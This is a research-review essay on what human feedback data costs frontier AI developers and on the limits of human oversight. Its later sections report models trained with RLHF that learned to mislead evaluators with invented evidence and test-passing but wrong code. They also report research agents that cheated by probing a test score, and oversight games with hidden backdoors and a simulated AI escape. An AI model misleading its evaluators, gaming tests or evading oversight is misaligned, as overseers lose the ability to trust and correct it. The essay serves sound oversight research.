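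Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its application to sell shares to the public, contains detailed accounts. The figures in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) do not list human data or contractors separately, but they give a rough upper limit on that spending. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion and an operating loss of $0.7 billion, so its operating expenses were about $17.0 billion. Computing and infrastructure accounted for $8.9 billion, which leaves about $8 billion for salaries, marketing, human data and everything else.

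When two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, sold shares in January 2026, they disclosed enough to estimate a tighter upper limit on their spending on human feedback and expertise. Epoch AI used their accounts to separate computing and staff costs from other expenses.

| Expenses | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for research and development | $142 million | $183 million |
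| Computing to run models for users | $38 million | $9 million |
| Staff | $48 million | $72 million |
| Everything else | $86 million | $48 million |

Payments to outside data companies would normally come under "everything else", so they were at most 61% of spending on research computing at MiniMax and 26% at Z.ai. They were probably much less, because that category also covers marketing, offices and other costs. The wages of annotators on the payroll would count as staff costs.

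### Human data compared with a final training run

In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Zhu and Kang estimated a much higher ratio, with labeling costing 3.1 times as much as computing in 2024. They added up estimated revenues for major labeling companies, including Scale, Surge, Mercor and Labelbox, and divided the total by the reported computing cost of training leading models released that year, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1-405B, Grok 2, DeepSeek-V3 and Mistral Large.

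Zhu and Kang counted only the computing for each model's final training run, as they acknowledge. Before that run, a developer also pays for experiments, failed attempts and models it never releases. The labeling companies' revenue, however, comes from all their customers and covers everything those customers bought, including data for unreleased models. For example, Google used Scale's data for its Gemini models, but none of the six models that Zhu and Kang name is a Gemini model. Developers can also reuse the same data for several models, while each training run needs its own computing.

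Some of the errors make labeling look too expensive, but others make it look too cheap. Data companies' revenues don't include what developers spend on labelers they employ directly, or on the researchers who write instructions and check the results. But the mismatch between the two totals is probably a bigger problem.

Zhu and Kang also compared data and computing costs for individual models. Training MiniMax-M1, a reasoning model, took about $500,000 of computing, and MiniMax used about 140,000 samples for reinforcement learning. At an assumed price of $100 per sample, the data would have cost $14 million, or 28 times as much as the computing. Training SkyRL-SQL, a model that turns ordinary questions into database queries, took 600 samples and $360 of computing. At the same price per sample, its data would have cost $60,000, or 167 times as much as the computing.

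They note that even at a tenth of this price, the data would cost about 3 times as much as the computing for one project and 17 times as much for the other. But the $100 is their estimate of what a person would charge, and they don't show that either project paid people for new labels. MiniMax described its data as "carefully selected", which could mean that much of it already existed. For MiniMax-M1, the data would cost as much as the computing at about $3.60 per sample. Human experts would therefore cost more than the computing, but AI labels, at the six cents Lee and colleagues estimated, would cost far less.

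The $360 for SkyRL-SQL also covers only extra training on top of an existing model, because it is far too little to train a capable language model from scratch. It still shows that a small team adapting an existing model can easily spend more on expert labels than on computing. For a company that trains its own models, the figure leaves out most of the computing bill.

Kandpal and Raffel made a more hypothetical calculation of what it would cost to pay people to write all the text that language models learn from in pretraining. At 1,000 words an hour and $10 an hour, for instance, a trillion words would cost $10 billion. This calculation is easy to confuse with these estimates, but most of the text already existed, and developers did not hire people to write it. The calculation is therefore relevant to what authors might be owed rather than to what developers spend on judging outputs.

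### Human data compared with all research computing

The final training run is a small part of what developers spend on computing for research. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) attributes 9.6% of this spending to the final runs of released models at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing that year, including roughly $500 million on final runs.

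For the Chinese companies, Denain and Wu took total research computing from financial filings and estimated the cost of each final run from the number of calculations it required:

$$\text{cost} = \frac{\text{calculations}}{\text{chip speed} \times \text{utilization} \times 3600} \times \text{price per chip-hour}$$

Utilization is the share of a chip's maximum speed that training actually achieves. At 25% utilization, a run of 3 × 10²⁴ calculations on chips that can do 9.89 × 10¹⁴ per second takes 3.4 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, it costs about $6.7 million. Denain and Wu mostly assumed utilization between 15% and 35% for pretraining and prices between $1.50 and $3.00. The same run costs almost five times as much under the most expensive combination as under the cheapest, so the percentages for the Chinese companies are approximate. The comparison also covers only three companies.

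Even so, counting all research computing changes the result a lot. The table below compares the same human data costs with both measures of computing. Its figures for Zhu and Kang's total are based on the assumption that final runs made up 9.6% to 22.6% of research computing at the developers they covered.

| Human data | Compared with final training | Compared with all research computing |
|---|---|---|
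| Labeling companies' revenue, 2024 | 3.1 times | 0.3 to 0.7 times |
| MiniMax-M1, at an assumed $100 per sample | 28 times | 0.1 times |
| OpenAI's forecast, probably for 2024 | About equal | 0.1 times |

The MiniMax figure in the last column is too low for the company as a whole, because it divides the assumed data cost of one model by the cost of nine months of research computing for all its models, including those that generate video. But to spend as much on human data as on research computing, MiniMax would have needed to spend ten times what Zhu and Kang assumed for M1. Its accounts rule out that much spending unless it employed the labelers itself.

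Which comparison is more useful depends on the company. A competitor that copies a known method can skip most of the experiments, so the final run is the more relevant computing cost, and human data may well cost more. For a leading developer dividing its research budget, all of the research computing matters, and human data probably costs much less.

### Human data compared with Anthropic's computing bill

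In the first half of 2026, foundation model companies paid Mercor about $560 million in total. Anthropic alone spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the same period, about 16 times as much, though that figure includes running Claude for customers, which is not a training cost. Epoch AI's estimates suggest that about 60% of Anthropic's computing went to research in 2025. If that share held in 2026, Anthropic spent about $5.4 billion on research computing in those six months, nearly ten times what all the foundation model companies paid Mercor.

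Including suppliers other than Mercor doesn't change the comparison much. The eight data companies take in about $6.5 billion a year from all customers. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, it would spend more in two months than all eight companies take in over a year. Even if the data industry's true revenue were twice as high, Anthropic's annual spending on computing and infrastructure would still be about three times as much.

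Spending on human data has probably also fallen relative to spending on computing. Surge, Scale, Turing and Invisible had combined revenue of about $2.3 billion in 2024, when Mercor was still small and Handshake had not yet started selling AI training data. The current total of $6.5 billion is a little under three times that, though it could be a serious underestimate because several of the figures are old. But according to Epoch AI, Anthropic's spending on computing has grown about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, which would be sixteenfold and ninefold over two years.

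Zhu and Kang found that labeling costs grew by a factor of 88 between 2023 and 2024, while the cost of computing for final training runs grew by a factor of 1.3. They noted that Mercor was largely responsible for the labeling increase and didn't expect growth at that rate to continue, but they still expected labeling costs to grow rapidly while growth in computing costs slowed. The factor of 88 can hardly describe the industry's total spending. Scale and Surge alone took in nearly $1.9 billion in 2024, so if total spending had grown 88-fold, it would have been little more than $20 million in 2023. The figure may be closer to an average of the companies' separate growth rates, in which a startup that grew a hundredfold counts as much as a company that was already large.

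The forecast could still be right about final training runs, since the figures from Anthropic and OpenAI also include spending on experiments and on serving customers. But it does not seem to describe developers' overall spending, where the amount spent on computing has grown faster.

### How much of the spending is for alignment

Public figures are not enough to reliably estimate how much of the spending on human data goes to alignment. Mercor's documents divide its revenue by type of customer, not by what the data was for, and a single rubric can combine oversight and capability work.

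If a quarter of the foundation model companies' payments to Mercor were for oversight, as in the earlier example of a lawyer's rubric, that would be $140 million for the half-year, or about 1.6% of Anthropic's computing bill for the same period. If all of the payments were for oversight, the share would be about 6%. Counting only Anthropic's own purchases from Mercor would lower these percentages, while including its other suppliers and its own staff would raise them.

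Comparisons that teach a model to refuse dangerous requests are clearly alignment work, and few customers would pay extra for them. Even at $5 each, the harmlessness comparisons in *Constitutional AI* would have cost only about $900,000 if human raters had made them. Developers now train models to act in far more complicated situations, which presumably takes more expensive data, but even a hundred times that cost would be about $90 million.

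To answer fully, a developer would have to separate oversight labor from capability labor in every task it buys. It would also have to estimate what it would have bought anyway to make a product that sells, because the alignment tax includes only the extra cost. No company's accounts include that amount, because it depends on a hypothetical model that was never built.

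## When people cannot judge the output well enough

Buying more human judgments helps only if they are mostly right. Developers often can't tell which ones are wrong, because no answer key exists for qualities such as helpfulness. Researchers usually measure how often raters agree instead of how accurate they are.

### How often raters agree

Stiennon and colleagues estimated that their labelers picked the same summary as the researchers about 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if both chose at random. The researchers agreed with one another about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons and 80% on the easiest. When they discussed the comparisons, agreement rose to about 95%. That suggests many disagreements arose because one person had missed something, though people may also give in to a confident colleague.

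A single labeler matched the researchers' choice 72% of the time, and the majority choice of three labelers matched it 77% of the time. If the labelers' mistakes had been independent and the researchers always right, the majority would have matched about 81% of the time. Either the labelers tended to make the same mistakes, or the researchers' own choices were unreliable.

InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that OpenAI had already selected them partly for agreeing with its researchers. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), OpenAI counted it against applicants if they agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives an agreement rate of 63% for Anthropic's annotators.

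Training raters doesn't remove the problem. For *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024), trained in-house annotators and people hired from the general public judged the same 209 pairs of answers, with ties allowed. They gave the same verdict on 70% of the pairs and opposite verdicts on only 4.5%, so most disagreements were about whether one answer was better or the two were tied. Raters were more deeply divided in MultiPref, a collection of 10,000 pairs, each judged by four annotators. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) classified about 39% of those pairs as having diverging preferences. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.27.

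Raters may also have no real opinion to report, and paying them more wouldn't give them one. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often make up a preference on the spot, especially about values. In two RLHF datasets, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict about harm for 18.6% of prompts.

Some labels bought as human judgments may come from language models. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, had crowd workers summarize abstracts on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Using keystroke records and a detector for machine-written text, they estimated that 33–46% of the workers used language models. Raters who compare two answers have less to gain from doing this, because clicking on an answer takes less effort than writing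 a summary. But a developer that pays a rater $5 for a comparison and gets a chatbot's opinion has overpaid for AI feedback and lost the independent check that human labels were supposed to provide.

### Training that misled evaluators

Raters' mistakes do more harm once a policy trains on them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained two small language models with RLHF and had people judge each model's outputs from before and after the training. One model answered questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. Evaluators could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The other model wrote programs to solve difficult coding problems. Evaluators had ten minutes per program and could write tests and run the code.

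For the reading questions, the researchers trained one reward model on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots, and another on human judgments of arguments about this kind of question. For programs, the reward was 1 if the code passed the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

| | Reading, general reward | Reading, task-specific reward | Programming |
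|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in answers that evaluators approved | 9.4 points | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that evaluators accepted, before and after | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. The reading model had learned to invent more convincing evidence and to argue more consistently for wrong answers. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the evaluators' tests. One of its programs passed all of those tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but often failed the first test an evaluator wrote.

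Low pay and lack of effort don't explain these results. Evaluators earned $3 for each correct verdict on a reading question, which is $60 an hour for someone who used all three minutes, as they did. They spent slightly longer on programs after RLHF than before.

Hiring more raters wouldn't have solved the problem either. Suppose every rater has the same chance of being right and their mistakes are independent. For a majority vote to be right 95% of the time, a developer needs about 7 raters if each is right 80% of the time, 15 at 70%, 65 at 60% and 270 at 55%. No number of raters is enough at 50%, and below that, adding raters makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

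With more time, people could have judged these questions well, because the correct answers to the reading questions came from people who had no time limit. Reading one of these passages takes 15 to 30 minutes, so careful verdicts would have taken perhaps five to ten times as long.

The models had only about 7 billion parameters, and the programming reward imitated human judgment without using human labels. But that reward matched the evaluators' verdicts almost as well as the evaluators matched one another (a correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.63). When Wen, Zhong and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less. The flawed reward therefore seems to have caused the problem, as in other cases of overoptimization, though here the policy also exploited weaknesses in people.

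The researchers also tried to catch misleading programs with a detector that uses a model's internal activity. A similar detector had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code. This one did little better than chance on the model that had learned by itself to mislead people.

### When checking takes longer than the work

AI agents can now work on a task for hours, and checking the result may take far longer. Suppose an agent takes an hour to write a program that a specialist needs two working days to check. If the agent runs around the clock, it creates enough work for 48 full-time specialists. Judging 128 attempts at the task would take one specialist about a year.

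Code review is the best-measured example of this problem. Programmers submit a change as a pull request, which a colleague is supposed to review before merging it into the main program. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) cites a report by GitHub, the largest code host, that AI agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month in June 2026. It also cites data on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, a company that sells software for tracking programmers' work. Between each organization's periods of lowest and highest AI use, the median time in review increased by 441.5%, and the number of pull requests merged without any review rose by 31.3%.

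*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. They reached that target in the tenth month. By then, the company attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI, and each reviewer was handling about twice as many as before. Within months of the announcement, automated reviewers covered more pull requests than people did, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment.

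Code quality didn't measurably decline. Programmers reversed or fixed merged changes about as often as before, which is the best evidence here that less human checking can be enough. But these figures include only problems that someone noticed. The company also let engineers choose when to start using AI, and He, Agarwal and colleagues consider the company an unusually favorable place to introduce the tools.

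Public projects don't show the same backlog. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the share of agents' pull requests merged without review fell from over 50% in the spring of 2025 to about 12% in February 2026, close to the rate for people's pull requests. Agents' pull requests also merged faster than people's in every month studied. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) also found that agents' pull requests tended to merge faster and receive more comments, although the overall differences were negligible.

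Quick approval could mean that a change was easy to check or that no one checked it carefully. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) reports that pull requests from OpenAI's Codex took a tenth as long to review as human ones, but says it is uncertain how carefully people examined them. Review time measures how long people spend checking, but finding out how many errors they miss requires checking the same code again.

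### Strong models with weak teachers

If good labels become too hard to get, developers might still be able to train on poor ones. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI with a small model in place of human raters. They trained the small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and then trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they trained the same large model on correct answers. They measured success as

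$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}$$

where each term is a model's accuracy, and the ceiling is the large model trained on correct answers. If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the ceiling 90%, the student has recovered half the gap.

Students almost always did better than their teachers, probably because a large pretrained model already has much of the ability the task requires, and the labels only have to show it which abilities to use. On 22 language tasks, students recovered more than 20% of the gap, and the largest often recovered over 50%. An extra training term that strengthened the student's confidence in its own answers raised the share recovered from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest teacher and largest student. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost nothing from the weakest teachers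 but sometimes more than 40% from teachers closer to their own size.

Students did much worse at reward modeling, the task that matters most for saving human judgment. On the data used to train ChatGPT's reward models, they usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%.

Part of the problem is that students learn their teachers' mistakes. When the teacher was much weaker, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data. Stopping when accuracy peaked would have recovered about five more percentage points of the gap in reward modeling, but finding the peak required correct labels. A theoretical paper, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), similarly concludes that the teacher must be fairly good and have well-calibrated confidence, and that the student must not train on its labels for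 too long.

The experiment may also make the problem look easier than it is. The large models were pretrained on plenty of human-level work, whereas a superhuman model's knowledge might be harder to draw out. Burns and colleagues also warn that future models may be very good at predicting what people would say, so they could learn human mistakes more easily than GPT-4 learned a small model's mistakes.

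In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) later found that success on familiar data can be misleading. They trained "student" reward models on labels from weaker "teachers" and tested them on other sets of human preferences. One student beat its teacher by 1.48 percentage points on the kind of data it had trained on, but by only 0.52 points on another dataset about harmlessness. Keeping a student's internal representations close to what they were before this training usually helped, but one student still did 2.61 points worse than its teacher on unfamiliar data.

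A larger improvement came when AI agents did the research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. The task was to predict which chat answers people prefer, with small models as teacher and student. Two researchers had spent seven days tuning existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% within five more days, for about $18,000.

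That method also worked on math and coding problems. But the agents could submit answers to the test as often as they liked, which probably inflated the 97%. Some cheated in ways none of the researchers had predicted, such as changing one answer at a time to see whether the score went up. When the researchers tried another of the agents' best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, accuracy improved by only 0.5 points, which could have been chance. They suspect they didn't draw out enough of what the model knew, so the method may still work at that scale.

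### Labels without people

A model might also label its own training data. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, look for labels that make sense together. Suppose a pretrained model has to mark four statements true or false:

- lying is more harmless than honesty
- honesty is more harmless than lying
- cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code
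- writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on software tests.

The first two can't both be true, and neither can the last two. If the model sees that honesty is more harmless than lying, it can also predict that correct code is more harmless than cheating. Marking the second and fourth statements true therefore gets a high score. The score for a whole set of labels is

$$U = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all the other labels}) - I$$

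where P is the probability the model gives to label y for example x, I is the number of contradictions, and α sets the balance between the two. The search starts with about eight random labels, then adds or changes one at a time and fixes any contradictions. It keeps changes that raise the score, and occasionally one that lowers it, to avoid getting stuck. The model then trains on the finished labels.

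On a test of which chatbot reply was more helpful and harmless, a model trained this way was right 68.0% of the time, compared with 65.5% for one trained on human labels. When judging math solutions and the truth of statements, it scored within about one percentage point of models trained on correct labels. The researchers also trained a version of Claude Sonnet 4 using a reward model built from 5,000 self-labeled comparisons. On average, this version did about as well as one trained with Anthropic's production human labels, though it was better at chat and safety and worse at math and code. But another reward model scored the results, so they don't show that people would have rated the two versions equally.

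The method can only find ideas that are already prominent in the model. In one test, Wen, Ankner and colleagues defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun. The model had no way to infer this rule and did no better than chance. People therefore still have to write down what they want and check that the model has interpreted it correctly.

A model may also learn to judge answers by something other than correctness. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested several related methods, including training on easy questions with known answers in the hope that the result carries over to hard ones. In some math problems, the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of two solutions. Many methods became less accurate because they followed the character's opinion. When the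 task was to judge whether political statements were true, most methods picked up on whether the statements were liberal or conservative.

The methods also had trouble when nearly all the training examples were of one kind, such as when almost every computer command is safe and a few are malicious. They often could not separate questions with a definite answer from questions of political opinion. None did well reliably, and combining methods only partly helped. The experiments used Llama models from 2024 that answered without reasoning first, so newer models might do better. But labels can be perfectly consistent and still describe what people like to hear instead of what is true, and detecting that requires someone who can tell the two apart.

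### Oversight as a contest

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how much weaker an overseer can be before oversight fails. They had language models play games in which a "Guard" tries to catch or stop a "Houdini", and rated each player with the Elo system from chess:

$$P(\text{Guard wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(H - G)/400}}$$

G and H are the Guard's and Houdini's ratings at that game. If Houdini is 400 points ahead, the Guard wins about 9% of the time. The researchers compared these ratings with each model's Chatbot Arena rating, which they used as a measure of general ability. The table shows the estimated chance of successful oversight when the overseen model is 400 points ahead in general ability.

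| Game | What the overseer has to do | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify a secret killer through discussion | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot hidden malicious behavior in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than the others, but a judge in a debate would be right half the time by guessing. More encouragingly, more capable judges were more accurate, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. In Backdoor Code, greater ability helped the attacker more than the inspector, mainly because stronger models wrote working backdoors more often. Those backdoors were no harder to detect.

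The estimates allow for a chain of overseers, where a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Smaller gaps between models make each step easier, but every step has to succeed. The calculation treats the steps as independent, and in the experiments, models played both sides and had instructions to deceive. The percentages are therefore a poor forecast of how people would do, but they show that an overseer's chances of success depend heavily on the task.

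### Was price the real problem?

The early papers on human feedback mostly described a shortage of time and money, but that shortage may have been a symptom of a deeper limit on what people can judge. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* classes careless mistakes as a problem that better methods could fix within RLHF. It classes people's inability to evaluate difficult tasks, and the possibility of misleading them, as problems that would require something other than RLHF. On this view, the price of a reliable judgment rises as tasks get harder, until no amount of money can buy one. Some projects can afford expert comparisons that take four hours each, but only because four hours is enough time to reach a reliable judgment.

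On the more optimistic view, AI critiques and debate can help evaluators keep up by directing them to the part of an output that matters, and this help should improve as models do. Checking can also remain much easier than doing the work. Wen, Qiu and colleagues spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' ideas than they would have needed to come up with them. But they expect hard-to-verify ideas to appear eventually if developers reward only results, and they suggest training agents to make their work understandable.

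The two views differ most on tasks where no small piece of evidence can settle a dispute. An assistant can point to an input that makes a program fail, and a person can run the program on that input to check. There may be no comparable evidence about the long-term effects of releasing a new gene into an ecosystem.

Training also makes the optimistic view harder to defend, because the policy adapts to whoever judges it. The evaluators in the 2024 experiment were as skilled after RLHF as before, but they made more mistakes because the outputs had changed. Help that makes people accurate today might therefore have to keep improving to keep them accurate. Researchers could test this by training a policy on assisted evaluators' verdicts, but only on questions with known answers, which excludes tasks that no one can judge.
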